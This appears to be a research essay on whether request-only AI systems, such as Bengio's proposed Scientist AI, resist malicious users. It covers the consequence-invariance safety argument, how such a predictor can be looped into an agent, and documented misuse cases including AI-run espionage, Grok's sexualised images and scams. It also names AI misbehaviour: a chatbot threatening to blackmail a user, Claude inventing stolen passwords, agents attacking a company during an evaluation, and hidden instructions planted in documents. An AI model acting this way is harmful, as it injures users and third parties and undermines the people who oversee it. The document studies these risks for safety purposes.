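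Requiring a human to start the system gives the supplier fewer chances. A system that automatically processed every document would read the hidden line the day it arrived, while a request-only system reads it only if somebody asks about that document. The damage depends on what the system can do during the run. If it can only display text to the chemist, the hidden line can at worst spoil the summary, perhaps by making the system leave out a warning. If it can send email, it may send out the formulas before she has read the first paragraph.

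Requiring a person to start each run can stop a malicious user who schedules a job in advance. Suppose an employee expects the company to dismiss him in the spring, so in January he sets an AI system to delete the laboratory's records in June. If he is dismissed, he has no account in June and can't start the job, so it never runs. If he still works there and still wants the records gone, he can ask the system again, and the requirement has only given him time to change his mind.

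As with Tallinn's loop, setting up the timer must not count as the human start. Even then, the employee could ask the system in January to wait until June and then delete everything. This follows the rule, because a person started the run, but it has the same effect as a timer. For the requirement to offer any protection over several months, the designer must also limit how long one request can keep a system running.

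Scheduled jobs can also do harm that nobody wants. A chemist might set an AI system to reorder a solvent every month, then move to another project while the drums pile up in a storeroom not designed for them. Requiring a new request each month prevents this, because she has no reason to make one after changing projects.

Someone who wants to free an AI from human control is malicious, at least from the developer's point of view, but some possible motives are unusual. Besides people who wish to do harm, Bengio and colleagues mention people who think humans should have less control over AI, and people who have grown emotionally attached to AI systems and want to remove the systems' restrictions for ethical reasons. They stress that nobody knows how common these motives are, or whether people who have them could direct a future system to undermine human control.

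A malicious user who obtains his own copy of the system can remove the requirement altogether. A misaligned AI could also get around it by recruiting an accomplice. Even if the AI ran only on request and could act only through its answers, a user it persuaded to help could start as many runs as it needed. The requirement protects against such a system only as long as nobody who can start it is willing to work for it, and a system with millions of users can try to persuade many people.

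In the last case, the chemist asks for a painkiller, follows the recipe, and breathes in a toxic gas. Shah and colleagues call this misalignment if the system had information about the gas, and a mistake if it didn't. They mention a similar case in which someone asks an AI to design a new compound that turns out to have destructive properties the AI didn't know about. The distinction matters for preventing further injuries because oversight of the AI's reasoning might reveal a danger, but only if the AI knew about it.

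When an honest person asks an AI system for help and its answer causes an injury, requiring a human to start the system could not have prevented it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions they received. They also cite an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. The user had started that conversation, and nobody had intended the threats.

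The longer an AI system can work on a single request, the less misalignment is prevented by requiring a human to start it. If a run takes a minute and ends in a displayed answer, the person who asked can check the result before anything else happens. But a single request can also start a run that lasts for days and includes thousands of actions, and misalignment can appear long after the person made the request. In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company during an evaluation that people had started, although nobody had asked them to.

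## How proposals for tool AI account for misuse

The tool and oracle proposals described earlier were meant to address a worry about the system's own aims. Karnofsky thought a tool would have none, and Yudkowsky doubted that a very capable system could do without them. Which of them was right matters a great deal to an honest user, but much less to the colleague whom the chemist in the earlier examples wants to poison, because the harmful aim in that case is the chemist's.

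If Karnofsky was right, the chemist sets P, the quantity the program maximises, to the chance that her colleague dies without anyone suspecting her. The program then displays the best plan, its likely effects and a few alternatives. An honest chemist looking for a painkiller wants the same features, because they let her check the plan and choose between options. If Yudkowsky was right, the program might have goals of its own and mislead the poisoner. That could protect her colleague, but no designer could count on it.

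### Oracles and the people who control them

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on oracles, including Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012), as attempts to contain a superintelligence that already exists. Containment, for example by cutting the machine off from every network, limits what an oracle can do apart from answering. It does not stop a poisoner from using the answers, because an oracle is only useful if its answers reach the people who ask.

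Drexler's separate AI services have no human-like goals, but a user can pursue her own by using several services in turn. She might ask one to design a compound, another to find a supplier and a third to write a plausible order form.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that people could misuse an oracle even if it worked exactly as intended, and that it could give its operator decisive power. The operator controls the oracle, unlike the poisoner, who is only one of its users. Suppose a government owns the only superhuman oracle and asks it how to read its rivals' messages, how to split the opposition and which generals are disloyal. Every answer is accurate and a person asked for each one, but within a few years nobody can remove that government.

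Restricting access to the oracle to keep out poisoners can make its operators more dangerous. If only twelve trusted people may use it, the chance that one of them is a poisoner is very small, as the earlier calculation showed, but those twelve people hold all of its power. Opening it to 100 million people spreads that power more widely but also gives poisoners access.

### A system without goals and a requester with one

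Scientist AI is a proposed design that explains data and estimates probabilities instead of acting. Bengio and colleagues, who proposed it in a 2025 paper, based it on an analysis of what makes an agent dangerous. They divide agency into three properties. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move, may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, as when a chess program prefers winning to losing.

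Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three properties to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one of them would deal with most kinds of loss of control. As a precaution, they restrict two in their proposed system, Scientist AI, which has no goals and can act only by giving the probability that an answer is true. In the ideal case, each question has exactly one correct probability, so the system cannot choose between answers based on their effects. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next, so the same question always gets the same result.

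The poisoner doesn't need a system with all three properties, because she already has a goal and the means to act on it, including a laboratory and money. She lacks knowledge, and Scientist AI is designed to have as much of it as possible.

Bengio and colleagues intend their design to prevent accidental loss of control, and write that preventing misuse will take further measures. Their examples of harmful uses include designing biological weapons, improving explosives and writing propaganda tailored to particular voters. A user could also have the system model how voters respond to the media, and use the results to suppress an opposition party. An honest political scientist might ask for the same model, and the system could answer both users accurately without having any view about elections.

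### How to turn a question-answerer into an agent

A user can also turn Scientist AI into an agent by supplying the two missing properties. Suppose a man wants to ruin a rival's restaurant. He writes a short program that contains his goal and a list of possible actions, such as spreading a false story about rats, complaining to the health inspectors, and booking every table under invented names. For each action, the program queries Scientist AI for the probability that the restaurant will close within a year if someone does it. The probabilities are 3%, 5% and 8%, so the program books the tables. A week later it records that the restaurant has started asking for deposits, includes this in its next queries, and picks another action.

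Bengio and colleagues describe the same procedure in general terms. Someone repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do to achieve a goal, has other software carry out the answer, and includes the result in the next question. Tallinn's "master" program worked in a similar but simpler way.

Scientist AI itself does not change when the man does this. It still has no goals or memory, and its probabilities are as honest as before. The goal is in the text of his program, the record of past events is in a file, and the software around the system can book tables. Each answer is a harmless forecast on its own, but the combined system pursues a goal over several weeks and adjusts when the restaurant defends itself, which is what people ordinarily mean by an agent.

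Requiring a person to start each run would hinder this only slightly. If the operator can tell programs from people, the man has to type the questions himself, carry out the winning action and type in the result. That might cut him from hundreds of rounds a day to a handful, which is still plenty for a plan to close a restaurant in a year.

The loop may also bring back the danger that Scientist AI avoids. Bengio and colleagues warn that asking the system for plans of action could reintroduce the risks of intermediate goals such as self-preservation, even though nobody rewards it for results. If the man is having second thoughts by week ten, for example, the best-scoring action might be one that stops him from switching the program off, because that makes the restaurant more likely to close. They also warn that anyone who converts the system into an agent without proper safeguards, perhaps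 for military or economic purposes, could cause the loss of human control that the design is meant to prevent.

They add that people could make the conversion without meaning to. For example, a company might connect the system to its purchasing software to save an employee from copying answers between windows.

The conversion is also hard to forbid because legitimate research uses the system in much the same way. Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use Scientist AI in a cycle. The system proposes several theories that fit the data and suggests experiments to tell them apart, then people run the experiments and add the results to the data. These experiments aim to reduce uncertainty about theories rather than to bring about a particular event. But an operator who saw only the questions might struggle to tell a scientist studying how restaurants fail from the man who wants one to fail.

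Bengio and colleagues also suggest that if society insists on having powerful agents, a version of Scientist AI turned into an agent, with safeguards attached, would be a good starting point. Apart from the safeguards, this system would have much the same parts as the one an attacker would build.

### The remedies in the 2025 paper

Bengio and colleagues name three kinds of remedy for misuse: technical safeguards, security measures around the system, and laws and regulations. For the first, they propose using Scientist AI itself to estimate whether a question or answer is too risky, and withholding the answer if it is. They stress that technical solutions can't deal with these risks alone, and call for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties.

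All of these measures would be just as useful for a system with goals, because they restrict which questions the system answers, who can use it, or what users may legally do. The lack of goals helps in one respect, since a filter without goals has no reason to let a dangerous answer through on purpose. However, a user with a private copy can remove the filter, leaving only legal restrictions.

Later in the same paper, Bengio and colleagues ask why anyone would want to build a superintelligent agent, given the dangers. One reason they give is defence. Hostile actors might turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, and regulations and treaties could make this less likely but not rule it out. Humanity might then need a safe superintelligent agent for protection, though they leave open whether one is possible. If they are right about the need for one, the existence of malicious users weakens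 the case for building only systems that answer questions.

### What consequence invariance means

In 2026, Bengio and a larger group argued formally that training is very unlikely to produce a Scientist AI with hidden goals. Bengio is co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit that develops Scientist AI. The argument concerns one component, the Predictor, which takes a question and gives a probability.

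Developers usually train language models to continue text that people have written. Because people have drives and ambitions, a model may learn to imitate those along with the words. To avoid this, the 2026 design labels each piece of text before training the Predictor. If a website claims that a solvent is harmless, the data record only that this website made the claim on a certain date. The Predictor has to use everything else it has learned to estimate whether the claim is true. Similarly, it learns to explain a villain's speech in a novel rather than to imitate it.

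The other part is consequence invariance, which means that nothing that happens after the Predictor gives an answer may count for or against it during training. Training adjusts the Predictor towards one target, the probabilities that follow by Bayes' rule from a fixed set of data and a starting set of beliefs. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

Suppose developers train two versions of the chemistry Predictor that are equally close to the target. One forecasts a shortage of a solvent, and buyers panic and cause the shortage. If the developers kept that version because its forecasts came true, they would be rewarding a system for making the world match its predictions. Repeated over many rounds, this could produce a system that is good at starting panics. Consequence invariance forbids them to choose on that basis. They may still include the panic in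 a larger data set for a later training run, as an event for the next Predictor to explain.

Bengio and colleagues give this a mathematical form. Take all the ways the future could go and relabel them, leaving the past alone and exchanging only futures that the starting beliefs treat as equally probable. Write σ for the relabelling, and Q(y | x) for the probability the Predictor gives to y under the condition x. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling,

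Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

The Predictor answers a question about one future exactly as it answers the matching question about that future's relabelled twin. The same test applies to training, so swapping the futures' labels must not change the score that training optimises or the probability of any training step. If training favoured Predictors that bring about event A over an equally probable event B, swapping A and B would change the score, and the training would fail the test.

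In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a point moves one step left or right along a line at each moment. The Predictor forecasts the next step, and its forecast influences which way the point goes. The relabelling here reflects the line around 0, swapping left and right. If an invariant Predictor leans towards "right" by some amount when the point is at −3, it must lean towards "left" by the same amount at +3. It therefore can't steer the point towards +5 from both positions, because that would require leaning right at both. It could still steer the point towards 0, which is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

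They prove that the target probabilities are consequence-invariant. A half-trained Predictor almost certainly isn't, because its mistakes are lopsided, so they require consequence invariance of the training process rather than of every Predictor it produces. They concede that it is hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether its training met this requirement.

### The safety bound and its assumptions

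A half-trained Predictor could be dangerous by accident, and the central theorem limits the chance of this. The designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human control. They also surround the Predictor with a guardrail that withholds any answer the Predictor itself expects to raise the odds of that event too much. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it raises those odds above a set limit, compared with never answering at all. The theorem then states:

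chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Before any training, the possible Predictors can be grouped by their distance from the target. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. Hypothetically, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

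Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harmful event is severe damage to 100 healthy users. Causing it might take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in all. If each error occurred in 1% of Predictors, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They call the 1% figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

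They expect C to be small because of consequence invariance. Training that ignores the effects of answers in the world cannot directly search for the rare Predictors that do harm. It could still favour them by coincidence, if something it rewards happened to correlate with being dangerous.

The proof takes only a few lines given these two claims, so the argument depends mainly on whether the claims are true. Bengio and colleagues support them with reasoning about the geometry of the space of Predictors. They say that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice, and that experiments could show that R isn't small, by finding many dangerous Predictors, but couldn't confirm that it is small. The argument also assumes that nobody has slanted the starting beliefs or the data towards a harmful result, and that any choices other software makes around the Predictor follow explicit rules that people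 can audit. It further assumes that a perfectly accurate Predictor behind its guardrail is safe enough.

### Why the bound leaves out malicious users

Bengio and colleagues list what their argument doesn't establish, including safety against deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor. The list also includes questions that an adversary has designed to cause errors, hidden instructions in documents, agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor, and data that someone has engineered so that the target itself leads to harm. In the last case, the malicious person never makes a request.

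Bengio and colleagues have some reason to expect the 2026 design to give partial protection against hidden instructions, though they leave a proper study to future work. The data would record the hidden line in the supplier's safety document as something the supplier wrote, so the Predictor should not treat it as an instruction to follow. The design would not stop the poisoner, because she asks the Predictor a question directly, and it is built to answer questions.

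A more basic reason the theorem doesn't apply to the poisoner is that it only limits the chance that training gives developers a Predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. Any other Predictor would serve her purpose. She would rather avoid a Predictor with a hidden agenda, since it might give her a false recipe.

The argument about rarity also doesn't fit the harm a malicious user wants. Damaging 100 users of a chatbot takes 10,000 wrong judgements, but letting one harmful recipe through may take only one. On the same illustrative figure, one Predictor in a hundred would make that error, and there are no further errors to multiply that probability down to almost zero. Bengio and colleagues limit their claims to harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones, and they exclude harm from isolated honest mistakes.

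Designers could try to make the guardrail cover malicious users by defining the harmful event as a user poisoning somebody with the system's help. The guardrail would then withhold answers likely to lead to that. But this safety case would assume that an accurate Predictor behind its guardrail is safe enough, which is what needs to be shown when users may be malicious. Bengio and colleagues note that many answers, each acceptable by itself, could add up to a larger effect. A poisoner could exploit this by splitting her question into twenty that each seem innocent.

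### Whether the limit survives in summaries

Bostrom and the Scientist AI papers state outright that a well-behaved question-answerer can still be misused, but only some parts of their texts mention this, so readers may miss it.

| Text | What it tells a reader about misuse |
| --- | --- |
| 2025 paper, abstract | Misuse is among the risks of AI agents, and non-agentic AI may avoid the risks of the current path |
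| 2025 paper, executive summary | The design targets accidental loss of control, and misuse needs further measures |
| 2025 paper, conclusion | Nothing specific; general AI may be possible without the catastrophic risks if it has no goals of its own |
| 2026 paper, abstract | The guarantees don't prevent someone from using the Predictor as part of an agent |
| 2026 paper, statement of scope | Deliberate misuse is outside the argument |
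| LawZero's announcement, 2026 | The argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse |

The abstract of the 2025 paper is the most misleading of these. Bengio and colleagues begin it by describing dangers "ranging from misuse by malicious actors to a potentially irreversible loss of human control", and end it by suggesting that focusing on non-agentic AI may avoid the risks. Someone who read only the abstract could fairly conclude that the proposal protects against misuse.

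That reader would be partly right. If nobody could obtain an AI agent, a criminal who wanted to run ten thousand frauds at once would have to carry them out himself or write software to do it. This would take more work, but how much more depends on how hard it is to turn a non-agentic system into an agent, and the man with the grudge against a restaurant needed only a short program. Non-agentic AI would be enough for a poisoner who wants a recipe, because she doesn't need the system to act.

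LawZero's web page on the 2026 paper reproduces part of its introduction but omits the statement of scope. In that excerpt, Bengio and colleagues mention misuse once, saying that misalignment may play a part when a malicious user gets dangerous knowledge out of an AI despite its safety training. This is reasonable, since a model that puts too much weight on pleasing people might give in to a persistent user. But a visitor who reads only that page sees misuse described as a by-product of misalignment, next to a design presented as a way to remove misalignment, and has to open the full paper to learn that misuse is a separate problem.

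LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), states the limit of its argument better than the web page does. It lists deliberate human misuse, isolated honest mistakes and larger agents built on the Predictor as matters that the argument does not cover by itself, and adds that LawZero is currently researching such agents. The summary that the researchers wrote for their own 2025 paper leaves out the limit.

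LawZero's announcement concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the system useful also makes deception extremely unlikely. For hidden goals, this follows from the argument if its assumptions hold. Quoted alone, however, the conclusion is misleading about misuse. A more accurate Predictor can be less safe in that case, because it gives a poisoner a better recipe.

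## What malicious users have obtained from systems that act only when asked

The strongest argument that request-only systems do protect people from malicious requesters is that these systems only answer. The requester has to do the work, and most people who want to do something terrible lack the skill, time, money or helpers. The poisoner who gets a perfect synthesis from the chemistry system must still buy the ingredients, run the reactions without injuring herself, and get the product into her colleague's coffee.

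If this labour objection is right, malicious people should gain least from systems that leave them the most work. Recorded cases, which mostly involve general-purpose request-only systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, allow a rough test. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the other means they have. For example, a burglar who already owns a map gains almost nothing by asking a chatbot for directions.

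Most of the cases come from companies' reports on users they have banned. A company sees only what happens on its own system, chooses which cases to publish, and often knows about the victims only from what the attackers typed. Nobody knows how many attackers went unnoticed.

### Designs that somebody has to build

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who developed drug-discovery software, asked one of their models for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold for predicted toxicity, including the nerve agent VX and several other known chemical weapons. Some of the new molecules had higher predicted toxicity than the known weapons.

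Urbina and colleagues made none of the molecules, so their toxicity was only predicted, and some may have been impossible to make. A poisoner with the list would have to work out how to make one, obtain chemicals that governments monitor, and avoid being killed while making it. Chemists had known about VX for decades, so its appearance on the list suggested that the model's search worked but gave nobody a new weapon.

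By 2026, people were using general-purpose models for comparable design work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One researcher with state support compiled an atlas of venom molecules and built a system for optimising new ones, aimed at targets involved in paralysis and pain relief. Another redesigned toxins by computer for a national programme, and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic does not claim that either researcher intended harm, and the same research can lead to medicines.

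There is less doubt about the purpose of a group in northern Yemen. It was developing a guided rocket and a ballistic missile that it hoped would fly more than 2,000 km. Its members used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software on the user's computer, to develop software for steering and stabilising the weapons, in place of human software engineers. They ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

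The group still had to build the rocket and fire it. They fired one, but the test appears to have failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. Within hours they asked Claude why the test had failed, so Claude was also shortening the physical work by helping them learn from it. They had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude, which they presumably kept after Anthropic banned their accounts.

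In all four weapons-development cases that Anthropic describes, the users already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. Someone without a rocket would have gained very little from the same guidance software.

### Advice on work done by hand

The best evidence about advice comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on tasks that model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

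The study randomly gave 76 participants access to the internet without AI, and 77 access to both the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received goals without instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

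The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded at all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Taken at face value, AI made success slightly less likely, with a risk ratio (the AI group's success rate divided by the other group's) of 0.79.

But nine successes are too few to establish much. The 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the results, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, the true rate with AI could plausibly be anything from under 2% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be far harder. They later calculated that a trial like theirs would have only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds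 of success.

The smaller results favour AI somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and those with AI did so about six days sooner. In the four tasks after basic pipette practice, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps staff tracked. It did worse where the models made mistakes. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, and beginners were poorly equipped to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

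Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the main analysis. They estimated a modest 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore don't rule out a small decrease in success or a more than doubled success rate.

A modest uplift could still matter when there are many users. In the earlier example, 100 malicious users with a 1% chance each had a 63% chance of at least one success. If AI raised each person's chance 1.4-fold, that figure would be about 76%. It would be about 52% at the bottom of the range and 93% at the top. This assumes that uplift on a laboratory task carries over to a whole attack, which nobody has tested.

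The trial could overstate or understate the danger. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory, buy materials without attracting attention, and combine the steps into one project, none of which the participants had to do. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI and were not allowed to study outside the sessions, while an attacker could practise for a year. The models have also improved since. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its 2025 models had clearly been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, and that it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models.

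Hong and colleagues tested beginners, who lack the skills that the objection relies on, but specialists already have them. One researcher in Anthropic's 2026 cases spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited and mainly clerical, such as help with data analysis and study design, partly because its safeguards had kept the researcher on its weakest models. In another case, a user had a newer model draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application proposed research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox and described access to high-containment laboratories. A scientist with such a laboratory routinely does the work that AI leaves undone.

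### Messages and false identities

Much of the work in a fraud is writing, so a system that only produces text on request can do much of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes criminals who fitted AI into their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it. One example is a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer errors.

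OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely operating from Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service aimed at young men in Indonesia. Paid advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. People using ChatGPT then took over the conversation and demanded larger and larger payments. OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The scammers' own records suggested an income of thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify.

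In the dating scam, the chatbot wrote only in reply to messages, so the human who started each exchange was the intended victim. An innocent person also starts the system when the chemist tricks a student into submitting her request.

The scammers still had to buy the advertisements, run the later conversations and collect the money. OpenAI judged that the advertisements were a key reason the scam found its targets. It drew a similar conclusion about political propaganda. Some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, probably mainly because some of the posting accounts were already more popular. A malicious user who asks an AI system for a thousand posts must find an audience for them some other way.

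Malicious users can get an audience through other people's publications, though. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* describes an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists and offered their articles to online publications. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of them. The same operators also produced political comments, but OpenAI found little evidence that many people engaged with those. The operators seem to have exaggerated their success in internal reports, which is another reason for caution about figures that come from attackers.

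Malicious users can also have other people do the work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026), another Cambodian operation may have contacted hundreds of targets with investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. The users mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars, though these claims were again unverified. Some conversations involved workers' debts, detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI couldn't establish what had happened to any individual, but the conversations fitted public reports of gangs that traffic people and force them to run scams.

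A malicious person therefore has to find labour but doesn't have to do the work themselves. This gang used ChatGPT to translate messages between its staff and record their fines and salary deductions, so the AI may have made forced labour easier to manage as well as reducing the amount needed.

### Break-ins that the system carries out

When a system can run commands as well as display them, the requester has much less to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a large extortion operation that used Claude Code and a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling AI-written ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays).

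The best-documented case is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the group behind it, which it labelled GTG-1002, was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

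Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators entered the targets, and Claude looked for weaknesses, broke in, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators approved moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen passwords, and the choice of what to take. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic estimated that the operators stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign".

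In one worked example in the full document, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If longer sessions went with longer reviews, the operator spent very roughly one minute for every 18 to 30 minutes of work by the AI.

Anthropic also put people's share of the total effort at 10 to 20%. If the AI's work would otherwise have taken people the same effort, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the AI's work was worthless. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. All of these estimates come from one company that could see only its own side of the operation.

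The 2026 cases involve smaller groups. A single French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Two undergraduates at a Chinese university helped run a campaign against roughly fifty organisations. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to the data-theft group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work in a theft of login tokens that lasted about 34 hours.

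Anthropic concluded that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals. In most of its computer-crime cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what was stolen. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, so the typical misuser probably achieves much less. But the labour objection concerns what an individual can do alone, and a lone activist who obtained 140,000 records is a serious counterexample to it.

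### Images that need no further work

Some malicious users need to do nothing more than make a request. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had a public account on the social network X, where anyone could ask it to alter a photograph. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Users began asking Grok to undress real women and children, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and it posted the results publicly.

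Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether those pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

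The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, estimated a higher number. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about three million. The Center's count included men and children as well as women, and it treated underwear and swimwear as sexual.

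With a sample that large, chance would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way, so the gap between 1.8 million and three million comes mainly from differences in what each group counted. The estimate for children is less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated more than 23,000 overall, but chance could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. Neither group could tell from the images who had consented, so even the lower figure may include pictures that users edited of themselves, as Musk had done.

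There were many victims. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" under a sexualised picture of herself. A user had typed one sentence to get Grok to post the picture, and the harm to her was done once it was posted.

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations into whether the images broke their laws, and several countries banned Grok. Gilmour's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (2026) reported that the British government pressed X to "ensure full compliance with UK law". X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January and the following week announced a ban on revealing pictures of real people. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that non-subscribers could still edit images after the first restriction, and Conger and colleagues found that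 Grok's own app and website still produced sexual content in private.

People had made fake sexual images for years before Grok. One of the largest forums for such material hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Making a video by older methods took some skill and effort, and its audience had to visit the forum. Grok removed both obstacles, which made such images easier to make and spread.

### Whether the remaining work protects anyone

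The cases run from a system that left its users everything to do to one that left them nothing:

| Case | What the requester received | What the requester still had to do | Recorded result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic molecules, 2022 | 40,000 designs | All of the chemistry, and the delivery | Nobody made them |
| Rocket group in Yemen | Guidance software | Build the rocket and fire it | One test, which appears to have failed |
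| Laboratory trial | Advice | All of the handwork | 5.2% succeeded, against 6.6% without AI |
| Fake dating service | Messages, pictures and an automated chatbot | Buy advertisements, continue the conversations, collect money | Probably hundreds of victims a month |
| GTG-1002 | Stolen data | Choose targets, check results, approve a few steps | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets |
| Grok | Published images | Nothing | Between 1.8 and 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks |

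The pattern partly supports the labour objection. The recorded harm was small or absent where somebody had to do difficult physical work, but malicious people got much of what they wanted where the remaining work was easy or needed only a computer. The cases involve different kinds of harm and users with different levels of skill, so the table can't show how much protection each unit of work provides. Governments and secretive groups may also have built things that no company knows about.

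A person asked for the molecules, the advice, the break-ins and the pictures, yet the results ranged from nothing to millions of images. Human initiation can't explain these differences, because it was present in every case. The attackers might still have done more harm with systems that didn't need a request, so it helps to look at how much the requirement hindered them in particular cases.

GTG-1002 had to enter each target by hand, so requiring a person to start each operation would have changed nothing. Its operators also approved several steps along the way, more than such a rule would require, because they wanted control and had to catch the AI's mistakes.

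One group, which included the two Chinese undergraduates, had removed the human start for part of its work. It kept thirteen AI agents running on a timer to collect publicly available material such as military documents. If the timer ran once a day, requiring a person to start each agent would have meant pressing a button thirteen times a day. But the same group's break-ins to other organisations were mainly hands-on work, in which people were already giving the instructions.

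Grok's users requested three million sexualised images in a few days, each asking for perhaps one or twenty. Requiring a human to make each request would have stopped one person from getting that many, because asking for them one at a time would have taken years.

Preventing an AI system from running commands itself hinders attackers more. If Claude had only displayed commands for GTG-1002's operators to type in, they would have worked at human speed. Based on Anthropic's estimate of their share of the effort, they might have managed a fifth or a tenth as many operations. A state spying service could still have broken into some of the same organisations, as such services did before AI. The lone activist might have managed much less. The restriction therefore protects only against users who can't write a short program like the one used by the man with a grudge against a restaurant.

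*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides some evidence on whether execution matters. It scored the risk, from 0 to 100, of each of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Scores were statistically indistinguishable between users who had only the chat window, those who connected through their own software, and those with tools such as Claude Code. On the face of it, withholding execution made no difference to how dangerous a user was.

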